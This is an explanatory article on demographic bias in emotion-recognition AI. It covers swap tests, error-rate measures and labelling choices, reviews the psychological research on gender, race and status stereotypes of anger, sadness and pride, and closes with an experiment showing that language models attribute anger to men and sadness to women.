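# Demographic bias in how AI systems judge people's emotional expression

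## Three judgements about emotion and how AI systems make them

Emotion AI, which researchers also call affective computing, is software that judges what people feel from their writing, speech or facial expressions. Dorn, Chance and colleagues note in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) that its uses range from product reviews and well-being monitoring to hiring and mental health. Such software shows demographic bias when it judges the same anger or sadness differently because of the person's gender, race or social standing, or when its mistakes affect one group more than another.

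An employee might write to a manager, "This is the third time I have raised this and nothing has been done." Someone could ask an AI system three different questions about this message.

In emotion attribution, the system guesses what a person would feel from descriptions of an event and the person, without any message from that person. The event might be that a colleague has reported a problem three times without result, and the person might be described as a woman or a junior clerk. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) set up the task this way in *Angry Men, Sad Women*. They told a language model to take the role of a man or a woman (a persona prompt) and asked, "What is the main emotion you would feel while experiencing this event". Because the model gets no message, it has none of the person's own words that could contradict a stereotype.

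In emotion recognition, the system receives an expression, such as a message, and names the emotion in it or rates its strength. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models a short written description of a person in a photograph and a list of 26 emotions, and asked which ones the person was most likely feeling. Such a description mixes expression with circumstance because it covers who the person is, what they are doing and where. In practice, then, recognition and attribution are not clearly separate.

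"The emotion in the message" is also ambiguous. In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) distinguishes between the emotion a speaker feels, the one the speaker tries to convey and the one a reader perceives. The employee may be furious, want to sound merely firm and come across as whining. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can infer the felt emotion from outward signs at all.

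Evaluation of the person goes further and draws a conclusion about the sender, for example that they are persistent, difficult, credible, ready for promotion or close to burnout. Mohammad lists suitability for a job, personality traits and health conditions among the things people try to infer from emotion, and considers these applications especially fraught.

A system can be biased in one of these judgements without being biased in another. For example, it might attribute sadness to a woman whose complaint goes unanswered and anger to a man in the same position. Given the actual message, it might still report equal anger for both, because it can rely more on the wording and less on the description of the sender. Asked whether the sender would make a good team leader, it might then call the man assertive and the woman difficult, even though it gave both the same anger score. Conversely, a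 company rule that forwards every message with an anger score above 0.7 to the personnel department applies the same threshold to everyone, but it will forward more messages from one group if that group's scores run higher. A stereotype could shape all three judgements, but finding out requires testing each one.

### How the systems work

The simplest systems use word lists, or lexicons, that pair words with emotions. They look up each word of a text and count the matches. The employee's complaint contains no word like "furious" or "outrageous", so a word list may well report no anger, though most readers would notice it. Mohammad, who co-created the widely used NRC Emotion Lexicon, cautions that word-emotion associations reflect how people perceived words at some point in the past, and differ between groups and subject areas.

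A trained classifier starts from a language model, such as BERT, that has already learned general patterns from a very large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of texts that people have labelled with emotions. The classifier gives each emotion a score, and someone must choose the threshold at which the emotion counts as present. Dorn and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05 when they tested SpanEmo and a classifier built on RoBERTa. A higher threshold would make both classifiers report emotions less often and miss more of them.

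Large language models of the kind behind chatbots need no special training for the task. A user describes it in a prompt, with or without a few worked examples, and the model writes an answer. These models are the most flexible of the systems because the user can ask for any of the three judgements, whereas a word list can do little beyond recognition. Their answers are also sensitive to the prompt's wording, so Dorn and colleagues picked at random from several differently worded instructions.

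Other systems take in faces, gestures, voices or skin conductance. Some process a picture and a text together, like the models in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* by Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), which predict emotions from social media posts. Others first turn the picture into a written description, which they give to a language model, as in the experiment by Herbert and colleagues. The method matters for bias. A caption that begins "a woman" turns a face into an explicit gender label. A combined model may rely on the text and make little use of the picture, a fault called modality collapse. Changing the face would then change little in the output, whatever the model has learned about faces.

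### What tells a system who is speaking

An identity cue is any information from which a system can learn or infer who is speaking. The most direct is a label in the prompt, such as "the sender is a man". A first name is less direct, and the complaint could end "Regards, Heather" or "Regards, Latoya". Pronouns and family words ("my daughter", "my son") indicate gender, and a job title in an email signature indicates standing. Faces and voices carry several cues at once. So does a stored profile, which may include a user's age, education and occupation and may reach the model even if the user mentions none of them in the conversation.

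Wording can be a cue to a speaker's demographic group. African American English (AAE, or AAVE in some papers) is a rule-governed variety of English spoken in many African American communities. One of its features is the habitual "be", as in "I be out every Friday", which marks something that happens regularly. A system that is never given a speaker's race can still respond to such features, so removing names and labels from the input does not remove every cue to the speaker's group.

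It also matters whether the cue belongs to a text's writer or to someone the text mentions. "My sister feels miserable" is about a woman, but anyone could have written it. Mohammad treats errors on text written by a group and errors on text about a group as separate problems.

### The swap test

The most direct way to look for bias is to change only the identity cue and compare the outputs. If f(x, a) is the anger score for message x with cue a, and a′ is the other cue, the difference between the outputs is f(x, a) − f(x, a′). This difference is zero for a system that ignores the cue.

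The idea comes from counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. Under their definition, the prediction for an individual should stay the same if that individual's protected attribute, such as race or gender, were different. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) adapts this definition to language models. Because two free-text answers will rarely match word for word, the adapted version requires only similar behaviour on whatever matters to the task.

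*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced an early swap test for emotion software. The test's 8,640 sentences were made by filling eleven templates, such as "<person> feels <emotional state word>", with names, noun phrases and emotion words. One pair is "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". Later designs vary several attributes together. For example, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) combines age, gender and nationality into eight versions of each prompt.

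Yang, Levy and colleagues point out in *Compared to What?* (2026) that any edit to a prompt changes its words as well as its meaning, and that language models sometimes change their answers after a harmless rewording. They therefore paraphrase the original text, altering about as many words as the identity swap does, and use the resulting changes in the model's answers as a baseline. For example, if the verdict changes on 12 of 100 messages when Heather becomes Latoya, and on 11 of 100 when "nothing has been done" becomes "nothing has happened", the change of name has had almost no effect beyond that of rewording.

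The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change, is also a coarse measure. It counts a change from "angry" to "calm" the same as the opposite change, so it cannot show whether one group is judged less favourably. It also misses shifts too small to change the verdict, such as a drop in a model's probability for "angry" from 0.95 to 0.85. Average gaps in the scores capture both the direction of changes and these smaller shifts, if the analyst keeps the plus and minus signs.

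A swap test is easy to run because it doesn't need a correct answer to compare against. But without one, a difference between the scores for Heather and Latoya doesn't show which score was wrong, or whether both were. Dialect is harder to test this way because changing a message's dialect also changes its wording.

### Counting errors

Where correct labels exist, researchers can measure two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of inputs without an emotion in which the system reports it. The false negative rate is the share of inputs with the emotion in which the system misses it. Here are invented counts for an anger detector on 200 messages from each of two groups.

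| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry messages | 50 | 50 |
| – system reports anger | 30 | 45 |
| – system misses it | 20 | 5 |
| Messages without anger | 150 | 150 |
| – system reports anger anyway | 15 | 30 |
| – system reports none | 135 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 15/150 = 10% | 30/150 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 20/50 = 40% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Correct overall | 165/200 = 82.5% | 165/200 = 82.5% |

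The detector is equally accurate overall for both groups, but it is twice as likely to report anger falsely in group B, and it misses four times as much real anger in group A. Group B is worse off if a report of anger leads to a reprimand, whereas group A is worse off if it leads to an offer of help.

Some papers give such disparities as ratios. Dorn and colleagues divide the false positive rate on AAE by the rate on General American English. A ratio of 2 could mean rates of 20% and 10%, as in the table, or 2% and 1%, so readers also need the underlying rates.

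*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses two related measures. A valence error occurs when a classifier labels a text positive but its author chose a negative label, or vice versa. A salience error occurs when the classifier labels a text neutral but its author reported a positive or negative emotion, so it is similar to a false negative.

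### Significant gaps and large gaps

A real gap between groups can still be tiny. Researchers usually check whether a gap might be due to chance by calculating a p-value, which is roughly the probability of a gap at least that large under an assumed model, normally one with no true difference. They commonly call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which the American Statistical Association approved in 2016, Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect. With enough data, even a tiny effect will produce a small p-value.

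Suppose anger scores run from 0 to 1, and messages signed by women score 0.01 higher on average than the same messages signed by men. The differences for individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 pairs, p is about 0.32, which is not statistically significant. With 10,000 pairs, p is far below 0.001, although the average gap is still only one hundredth of the scale.

Effect sizes can also mislead about how big a gap is. One common measure, the paired Cohen's d, divides the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps. In the example that gives 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, which is small by the usual conventions. If the system instead adds almost exactly 0.01 to the score of every woman's message, so that the standard deviation falls to 0.002, the effect size rises to 5 even though the average gap is still 0.01. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which changes one field at a time in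 the profiles of simulated survey respondents, points out this problem and also reports each shift relative to the spread of answers among real people.

Running many tests also raises the chance of false positives. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 tests, and at the 0.05 level about 22 would look significant by chance even if no system were biased. They therefore divided the threshold by 438.

A gap of 0.01 will change the outcome only for messages that already score close to a cut-off. There may be a handful of these in one office and thousands on a large platform, so whether the gap matters in practice depends on the application.

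### Who decides what the correct label is

Error rates presuppose a correct label, and for emotions there are three main places to get one.

Most datasets use outside annotators, who did not write the text and usually know nothing about its author. In *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), a shared competition in emotion detection, annotators scored each emotion from 0 to 3. An emotion counted as present if at least two annotators had chosen it and the average score was above 0.5. If five annotators scored the anger in the employee's complaint as 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average would be 0.6 and the message would be labelled angry, but if the first annotator gave it a 1 instead, the average would fall to 0.4 and it would be labelled not angry. Other projects take a majority vote, which, as Mohammad observes, tends to record the view of the majority group.

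Labels can also come from annotators in the speaker's own community. Dorn and colleagues let only African American annotators fluent in African American English decide the labels for tweets with many features of the dialect. They call these labels "silver" rather than gold because a few people cannot speak for a whole community. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared annotators who matched a text's author in age group, gender and race with annotators who differed on at least two of the three.

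The speaker can also supply the label. Li and colleagues asked people to submit their own social media posts and label the emotions expressed in them. Smirnov and colleagues used posts from TalkLife, a platform where users tag each post with their mood. These tags describe how the writer feels, whereas Li and colleagues' labels describe what the post expresses. Bagdon and colleagues collected labels for both the emotion an event had triggered and the emotion the writer expressed in a post about it, since the two can differ.

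Whether an evaluation reveals bias can depend on whose labels it uses. For example, an AAE speaker might write a joking message that outside annotators label as angry. If a classifier trained on their labels also predicts anger, its prediction is correct by the annotators' labels but a false positive by the speaker's own account. If annotators make this mistake mostly with one group, a benchmark built on their labels will give the classifier a higher score for repeating it.

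Self-report is not always the better standard. Mohammad points out that people cannot fully determine their own emotional state. The right label also depends on its use. A crisis service needs to know whether the writer is in distress, so the writer's own account is the closest thing to a correct answer. If the employee wants to know how the complaint will sound to the manager before sending it, the judgement of outside readers is the relevant one.

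## How people's judgements of emotion depend on gender, race and status

Psychologists ran swap tests on people long before anyone ran them on software. They show two groups of participants the same crying baby, face or angry remark, tell each group something different about who the person is, and compare the answers.

Many of these experiments concern emotion stereotypes, which are shared beliefs that members of a group tend to feel or show certain emotions. Others concern display rules, which are social norms about who may show which emotion, and when. Someone can hold a stereotype without enforcing a matching rule. For example, a manager may expect men to get angry more often than women but still give both lower ratings for shouting.

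### Who people think is angry, sad or proud

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Sex Differences*, Condry and Condry (1976) had 204 men and women rate one infant's emotional responses to four stimuli. Half the raters believed the infant was a boy and half believed it was a girl. When a jack-in-the-box upset the infant, raters tended to call the reaction anger if they thought they were watching a boy and fear if they thought they were watching a girl. Herbert and colleagues cite this as an example of the human bias that language models may inherit.

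The result has not replicated well. FORRT's *Sex Differences*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists two later attempts. Steuer and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2010, and their participants did not rate the infant differently depending on the label. In a 2019 thesis, Miller found that people's explanations of why a baby was crying did not depend on the label either. Adults in 1976 may have held stronger stereotypes, or the original result may have been a fluke. In either case, the original result is weak evidence for claims about people today.

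The evidence is firmer when researchers ask people directly what they believe. In *The Gender Stereotyping of Emotions*, Plant, Hyde and colleagues (2000) asked participants about 19 emotions. Participants thought men felt and showed more anger and pride than women, and they associated most of the other emotions, including sadness and fear, with women.

People still hold some version of the belief that expressing anger is masculine and expressing sadness is feminine. In *Anger at work*, Porat and Levy Paluck (2024) asked 842 people to rate how masculine and how feminine it was to express each emotion at work, from 1 to 7. Anger averaged 3.83 for masculine and 2.83 for feminine, while sadness averaged 2.69 for masculine and 3.80 for feminine. All four averages are below the midpoint of 4, so few people can have endorsed the stereotype strongly, but both emotions show a gap of about one point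 in the expected direction.

People also hold stereotypes about how status affects emotion. In *Sentimental Stereotypes* (2000), Tiedens, Ellsworth and Mesquita described high- and low-status people who had the same success or failure. After a failure, participants expected the high-status person to feel angry and the low-status person to feel sad or guilty. After a success, they expected the high-status person to feel proud and the low-status person to feel appreciative. Participants also inferred status from emotion, guessing that angry and proud people ranked higher.

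People's tendency to infer higher status from anger than from sadness has been weaker in newer work. In Porat and Levy Paluck's first experiment, participants guessed a worker's position on a scale of 1 (subordinate), 2 (equal) and 3 (boss). The angry worker averaged 2.34 and the sad one 2.22. The gap was similar in one of the three later experiments and not significant in the other two.

### Reading a face

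Beliefs about a group can most affect how people judge an emotion when the expression is ambiguous. Plant and colleagues showed participants photographs of faces that blended anger with sadness. Participants saw more anger in the men's faces and more sadness in the women's, although the poses were the same.

By contrast, Plate, Woodard and Pollak found in *Model gender influences emotion categorization* that 84 adults needed less anger in a woman's face than in a man's before they called it angry. The faces ran in small steps from neutral to angry. A slight frown may stand out more on a woman because people expect her to look calm. The stereotype would then make observers miss anger in a mixed expression and overstate it in a plain one. This explanation is speculative, but "people see less anger in women" is too simple a summary of the evidence.

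A person's gender identity can also affect how others judge their emotions. Van der Wel and colleagues (2024), in *Is Emotion Perception Altered by Gaze Direction Gender Appearance and Gender Identity*, found that participants saw transgender male faces as angrier and less fearful than cisgender male faces, with the opposite pattern for female faces.

Research on race has concentrated on anger. In *Facing Prejudice*, Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003) showed white participants short films in which a computer-generated Black or white face changed gradually from hostile to happy. Participants pressed a key when the hostility seemed to have gone. Those with stronger implicit prejudice, measured by how quickly they paired Black and white faces with good and bad words, saw hostility last longer on the Black faces. When the films ran from happy to hostile, participants with stronger prejudice saw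 hostility appear sooner on the Black faces. Prejudice made no such difference for the white faces. The samples were small.

Halberstadt, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Racialized Emotion Recognition Accuracy and Anger Bias of Children's Faces*, showed 178 prospective teachers clips of Black and white children making emotional expressions. The teachers mistook other expressions for anger more often when the child was Black. In classifier terms, their false positive rate for anger was higher for Black children.

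### What people report feeling

Researchers can test whether a stereotype is accurate by comparing it with what members of the group report. For anger and gender, the two disagree. *Sex Differences in Aggression in Real-World Settings* (Archer, 2004), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies), found that men were more physically aggressive than women, but that the two did not differ in anger. *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women’s Workplace Anger* (McCormick-Huhn and Shields, 2021) also concludes from earlier research that there are few differences in how often men and women feel or express anger.

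Pride, the other emotion in the male stereotype, shows the same mismatch. *Gender Differences in Self-Conscious Emotional Experience* (Else-Quest, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) found almost no gender difference in reported pride across many studies. Women reported slightly more guilt and shame, so the stereotype that women feel these emotions more has some basis.

In *Anger in Black and White*, Mabry and Kiecolt (2005) analysed a national American survey and found that African Americans neither felt nor expressed more anger than white Americans.

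Porat and Levy Paluck describe an analysis by Sloan (2004) of 320 incidents of workplace anger from the 1996 General Social Survey. High-status workers reported feeling less anger than low-status workers, but they were three times as likely to report showing it. Yet observers in several experiments believed that high-status people feel more anger. The observers may have assumed that people who show less anger also feel less.

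A display rule could produce the same error about women. *The Anger Gap* reviews studies in which women expressed less anger than they felt. An observer who judges only by what women show will underestimate their anger, and so will a text classifier that learns from what people write.

Stereotypes can also bias self-reports. Barrett, Robin and colleagues (1998), in *Are Women the "More Emotional" Sex?*, asked people to describe their emotional lives in general and then to record their feelings during social encounters in a diary. Women described themselves as more emotional than men did, but the diary entries showed little difference. People seem to rely on beliefs about their group when they summarise their feelings from memory. A mood tag on today's post is therefore better evidence about a group's feelings than an answer to "How often do you get angry?"

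### What anger earns and what it costs

The experiments described so far measured how observers judge what someone feels. Experiments on what observers conclude about a person who shows the feeling have much less consistent results.

The idea that expressing anger can raise a person's status goes back to *Anger and Advancement Versus Sadness and Subjugation* (Tiedens, 2001). In one of its four studies, 91 business students watched a job applicant describe a bad event in his previous job and say it had made him angry or sad. Students who saw the angry version judged him more competent and thought he deserved more status and a higher salary. They also liked him less and were less inclined to hire him, which summaries often omit.

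Brescoll and Uhlmann (2008), in *Can an angry woman get ahead?*, varied the gender of the angry person. Across three studies, angry men received more status than sad men, but men and women alike gave angry professional women less status than angry professional men. A female chief executive lost status for anger just as a female trainee did. Angry women also received lower salaries than angry men.

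Brescoll and Uhlmann traced the gender gap to how evaluators explained the anger. Evaluators tended to attribute a man's anger to his circumstances and a woman's to her character. When the angry person gave an external reason, such as a colleague's misconduct, the gap closed.

Psychologists tested the same explanation in 2009 with photographs of emotional faces, each paired with a reason for the emotion, such as a recent argument. Participants later had to decide quickly whether each person was "emotional" or "having a bad day". They chose "emotional" more often for women, even though they had read equally good reasons for both sexes.

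Gender and race also affect how much influence people gain by expressing anger. In *One Angry Woman* (2015), Salerno and Peter-Hagene told 210 participants that they were deliberating online about a murder case with five other jurors. The researchers had scripted all five so that four agreed with the participant and one, given a man's or a woman's name, held out. Participants became less sure of their own verdict when a male holdout argued angrily, but more sure when a female holdout made the same argument with the same anger. A calm or fearful holdout had no effect. In a follow-up, *Women and African Americans Are Less Influential When They Express Anger During Group Decision Making* (2019), Salerno, Peter-Hagene and Jay again found that anger helped white men more than it helped women or African Americans.

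Larger experiments have cast doubt on both the claim that expressing anger helps men and the claim that it hurts women. These claims were the standard account for about a decade.

#### The newer experiments

Porat and Levy Paluck ran four experiments with 3,852 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, publicly fixing the hypotheses and analysis beforehand. The first two were set in a meeting where someone opens a laptop against the rules and a colleague, Amanda or John, complains either angrily ("This makes me just so angry") or sadly. On an 11-point scale of deserved status, the angry colleague averaged 5.58 and the sad one 6.37, and it made no difference whether the colleague was Amanda or John.

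The second experiment added a colleague who showed no emotion, because a gap between the angry and sad colleagues could mean that observers punish anger or that they reward sadness. Participants gave the sad and unemotional colleagues about the same status and the angry one less, so they were punishing anger. Salary did not change.

The other two experiments used a job interview much like the one in the classic studies. In one, the applicant lost a client because a colleague had stopped for a personal errand on the way to a meeting, and anger had no significant effect on status. In the other, traffic was the cause, and anger lowered status again. This comparison is only suggestive because it is between separate experiments, but it fits Brescoll and Uhlmann's finding about external reasons, and a good reason seems to protect an angry man's status as well as an angry woman's.

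The traffic version was also the only one in which gender affected status, with anger lowering men's ratings more than women's. Angry men had an average status rating of 5.89 and sad men 6.61, compared with 6.45 for angry women and 6.65 for sad women. The p-value for this pattern was 0.03, which does not meet the threshold of 0.004 that Porat and Levy Paluck had set for that experiment because they ran many tests.

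*Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race* (Marshburn, Cochran and colleagues, 2020) found the older pattern for gender. The researchers asked 630 students at a Californian university to act as human resources managers and rate a job applicant. The file gave the applicant's name, gender, ethnicity and degree, and ended with a note that the applicant "became angry" or "became sad" when a coworker challenged them. The researchers combined ratings of status, power, independence and salary into one standardised score with an average of zero.

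| | Angry | Sad | Change with anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.24 | 0.11 | −0.35 |
| Men | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

Anger clearly lowered the women's scores but hardly affected the men's. Yet the students also rated angry applicants of both sexes as more competent than sad ones, so they seem to have thought angry women were capable but still deserved less.

To measure whether anger costs women more, one has to subtract twice:

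(angry woman − sad woman) − (angry man − sad man)

A negative number means that the penalty is larger for women. The difference is −0.35 − (−0.08) = −0.27 in Marshburn and colleagues' scores and −0.20 − (−0.72) = +0.52 on the traffic experiment's 11-point scale. Each gap is roughly a third of a standard deviation, so two experiments of decent size found gaps of similar magnitude in opposite directions.

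McCormick-Huhn and Shields set out to extend the penalty for women's anger and found the reverse. In four studies in early 2018, they showed 1,095 participants a comic strip of an employee angrily telling someone on the phone that a project had gone to somebody else. In the first study, participants gave the white woman more status than the white man (4.14 against 3.78 on a 7-point scale) and judged her anger more appropriate and less due to temperament. The second study repeated this with older online workers. Salary did not differ in either study.

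They attribute the woman's advantage to the #MeToo movement, which was then filling the news with sympathetic accounts of angry women. One finding supports this: on some measures, the advantage appeared only among participants who followed the news closely. But every character in the strips was angry, so the double subtraction can't be done without a calm version. Participants may have favoured women in a dispute over an assignment whether or not they were angry.

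PsyPost's *Women face backlash when expressing anger about gender inequality* describes two newer studies in which 481 people read about a political candidate named Sarah Wilson, who talked about gender inequality with or without anger. Her anger drew a backlash, but no participant read about an angry man, so these studies also cannot show whether a man would have avoided it.

#### How well the findings have held

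| Experiments | Participants | Status of angry women compared with angry men |
|---|---|---|
| Brescoll and Uhlmann | Three smaller studies | Lower |
| McCormick-Huhn and Shields | 1,095 | Higher |
| Marshburn and colleagues | 630 | Lower |
| Porat and Levy Paluck | 3,852 | No difference in three experiments, higher in one |

Porat and Levy Paluck suggest that a few influential early studies with small samples made the question seem settled. They point to two doctoral dissertations, from 2009 and 2013, that tested related questions, did not find the original effects and were never published in a journal. Their explanation is plausible, but it does not account for Marshburn and colleagues, who found the penalty with a fairly large sample.

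Attitudes may also have changed, though Porat and Levy Paluck doubt it because their participants still regarded anger as masculine. That argument is weaker than it seems, because people may still hold this stereotype but no longer punish women who break the display rule by showing anger.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scenarios. An applicant who "became angry when challenged by a coworker" sounds touchier than an employee who is angry about having just lost a project. The participants also differed. Three quarters of Marshburn and colleagues' students were women, and the researchers dropped 200 people who could not recall the applicant's race or gender, so all the remaining students had noticed this information. But the results were generally similar with everyone included.

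The broader claim that anger raises a man's status has less support than the claim about women. Porat and Levy Paluck found no gain in any of their four experiments, and angry men did no better than sad men in Marshburn and colleagues' data. Porat and Levy Paluck also mention research in which mild anger raised status and intense anger did not. If that is right, the older finding may partly hold for mild anger.

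### Black women's anger

American culture has a stereotype of the "angry Black woman". Motro, Evans and colleagues (2022) tested its effects in *Race and Reactions to Women's Expressions of Anger at Work*. Observers were more likely to blame a woman's anger on her personality when she was Black than when she was white, and this explanation was associated with lower ratings of her performance and leadership ability. Brescoll and Uhlmann proposed the same mechanism for women in general, and race makes it stronger.

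Other experiments don't find the extra penalty. Marshburn and colleagues described applicants as white, Black, Asian or Latino, and the penalty women received for anger did not differ significantly between the groups. Angry Black women averaged −0.11 and angry white women −0.41. Angry Black men had the highest average of all sixteen combinations, at 0.41, the opposite of what the stereotype of Black men as threatening would suggest. Each average comes from only 30 to 45 students, so none is strong evidence on its own. Only 2 percent of the sample was Black, and seeing an applicant's ethnicity printed on a form may have made students wary of appearing prejudiced.

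In McCormick-Huhn and Shields's last two studies, participants rated angry Black women higher in status than angry white men, as participants in the earlier studies had rated angry white women. In the first of the two, the advantage was 0.73 points among participants who strongly believed that women get fewer opportunities at work, and close to zero among those who did not. The researchers did not compare Black women with white women directly, so their result does not contradict that of Motro and colleagues.

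Some theorists expected Black women to escape punishment altogether. Livingston, Rosette and Washington reported in 2012 that white women and Black men lost status as leaders when they behaved dominantly, but Black women and white men did not. They reasoned that the stereotype of Black people as aggressive conflicts with the stereotype of women as gentle, so observers have no clear expectation for a Black woman to violate. *Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* puts that finding in serious doubt. It is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected data. In this study of 1,996 participants, Black women, white women and men all lost status for behaving dominantly. FORRT's *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?* records an earlier student replication that also failed. People can be dominant without being angry, but the two are similar enough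 that an exemption for Black women's anger looks unlikely.

Race may change how people judge gendered emotions. In Day and Henniger's (2022) conference poster, *The Effect of Angry and Sad Facial Expressions*, participants rated the warmth and competence of angry and sad faces. The effect of showing an emotion that did not fit the person's gender depended on the person's race. This interaction appeared again in a second study with different pictures.

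### Pride

Researchers have studied pride much less than anger. *Expressing Pride* (Brosi, Spörrle and colleagues, 2016) compared men and women who expressed pride or happiness. Pride made people seem more agentic, meaning assertive and able to get things done, and better suited to leading a task. It also made them seem less warm and more hostile. The increases in perceived agency and hostility were both larger for women.

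Observers rated men and women who expressed happiness in line with gender stereotypes, but these differences disappeared when the men and women expressed pride. Showing pride therefore brought women closer to men in perceived ability, but it also disadvantaged them socially. This suggests that showing a "male" emotion can help a woman as well as harm her.

### What a system that copied people would do

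An AI system that has picked up these patterns should show them in swap tests. Some of these predictions are stronger than others because the evidence from people is stronger for some patterns.

| Judgement | Prediction | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion attribution | For the same event, the system guesses more anger and pride for men, and more sadness and fear for women | Consistent for stated beliefs; self-reports of anger and pride show little or no matching difference |
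| Emotion attribution | After a failure, it guesses anger for a manager and sadness or guilt for an assistant; after a success, pride for the manager and gratitude for the assistant | Clear in the original work; the reverse guess, from anger to rank, is weak in newer experiments |
| Emotion recognition | In an expression that mixes anger and sadness, it finds more anger if the person is a man | Supported for mixed expressions; one experiment with plainly angry faces points the other way |
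| Emotion recognition | It has a higher false positive rate for anger on Black faces | Found with adults' and children's faces; depends on the observer |
| Evaluation of the person | It explains a woman's anger by her temperament and a man's by the situation | Found in 2008 and 2009, reversed in 2018 |
| Evaluation of the person | It gives an angry woman less status than an angry man | Contradictory |

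If AI systems judge emotion the way people do, their judgements of men and women should differ most when the emotion is least clear from the input. The difference should be larger when a system is given only "a colleague took the credit for your work" than when it is given "I am furious that he took the credit". A stated reason for the anger should also narrow any gap in how the system evaluates men and women. For example, if the employee's complaint adds that a colleague deleted the earlier reports, a system that treated the woman more harshly should treat her more like the man.

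Tests of how anger affects judgements of status need a calm or sad version of each message as well as an angry one, so that the tester can work out how much anger changes the rating for each group and compare the changes. Suppose a chatbot rates an angry man's suitability for promotion at 6 out of 10 and an angry woman's at 5. If it rates the calm man 8 and the calm woman 7, anger lowered both ratings by two points, and the chatbot has a bias against women that is unrelated to anger.

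Even a clear result on status would be weak evidence of where a system's bias came from, because the human experiments disagree. A system that penalises angry women matches the 2008 and 2020 experiments, one that favours them matches the 2018 experiments, and one that penalises both sexes equally matches two of the four 2024 experiments. The attribution predictions are more useful for detecting a copied stereotype because people's beliefs are consistent in direction, while self-reports of anger and pride are not.

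## Guessing a feeling from an event and a group label

In a swap test on emotion attribution, researchers give a language model the same events under different group labels and count the emotions in its answers.

### Angry men and sad women

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran the founding experiment on gender in January and February 2024. They tested GPT-4, Mistral-7b and three sizes of Llama 2, all of which newer models have since replaced.

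Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues took their events from ISEAR, a survey in 37 countries that Scherer and Wallbott reported in *Evidence for universality and cultural variation of differential emotion response patterning* (1994). About 3,000 people described situations in which they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness and shame. One wrote, "When I had a serious argument with a dear person." Plaza-del-Arco's team removed empty answers, which left 7,586 events.

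For each event, they told each model to answer once as a man and once as a woman, naming the main emotion in one word. They used three different wordings of the persona prompt, so each gender had 7,586 events × 3 wordings × 5 models = 113,790 prompts.

| Emotion | Man persona | Woman persona |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 (11.6%) | 7,042 (6.2%) |
| Frustration | 9,419 (8.3%) | 5,990 (5.3%) |
| Pride | 3,275 (2.9%) | 1,392 (1.2%) |
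| Sadness | 6,886 (6.1%) | 10,635 (9.3%) |
| Fear | 10,604 (9.3%) | 12,589 (11.1%) |
| Joy | 4,415 (3.9%) | 6,520 (5.7%) |

The percentages are shares of all prompts. They slightly understate the true rates because the researchers discarded the 6% of answers longer than one word.

All five models attributed anger and pride more often to men and sadness more often to women, but the size of the gap varied a lot. Llama2-70b answered "anger" to 14.4% of prompts when answering as a man and 2.8% as a woman. The rates were 7.1% and 3.9% for GPT-4, and 13.7% and 11.5% for Mistral-7b. For guilt and shame, the gender with the higher rate varied by model. For example, Llama2-70b attributed guilt more often to women, while Llama2-13b attributed it more often to men. The models reproduced the best-known parts of the human stereotype more reliably than the rest.

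The label often made no difference. When a model assigned anger to the man, it also assigned anger to the woman in 53% of cases. In the other cases, it often assigned her sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues think the difference matters because anger implies that a person deserved better and wants to act, whereas sadness implies helplessness.

### What the people in the events had felt

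Each event in the survey is labeled with the emotion the person reported feeling, so the researchers could check the models' guesses. For example, when the event was an argument with a dear person, Llama2-7b guessed sadness for a woman and anger for a man. The woman who reported the argument had felt angry.

For a systematic check, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had Llama2-13b choose from the survey's seven emotions and calculated its precision and recall. Recall for anger is the share of events labelled "anger" for which the model also chose anger, so it equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of the model's "anger" answers that matched the respondent's label. Recall divided by precision is the number of times the model chose an emotion per event with that label.

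| Emotion and persona | Precision | Recall | Model's choices per 100 labelled events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, man | 0.51 | 0.93 | 182 |
| Anger, woman | 0.81 | 0.49 | 60 |
| Sadness, man | 0.85 | 0.88 | 104 |
| Sadness, woman | 0.46 | 0.98 | 213 |

The model missed 7% of the anger when it answered as a man and 51% when it answered as a woman. It chose sadness about as often as it should for men and more than twice as often as it should for women.

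Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from stereotypes. If the model had learned how men and women really differ, its mistakes should not match those stereotypes so closely. The survey's design supports this conclusion. It asked everyone about all seven emotions, so anger should make up roughly a seventh of both the men's and the women's events. The data therefore don't explain why the model attributed more anger to men.

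But the same design means that the survey can't show who gets angry more often in daily life, or, because each event has only one respondent, how a man would have felt about an event that happened to a woman. There is some evidence of a real gender difference. *Gender and Culture Differences in Emotion* (Fischer, Mosquera and colleagues, 2004) reanalysed data from 37 countries, apparently from this survey, and found that men reported more "powerful" emotions such as anger, while women reported more "powerless" ones such as sadness and fear. But Archer's meta-analysis found no gender difference in anger, and people's summaries of their own feelings may follow stereotypes.

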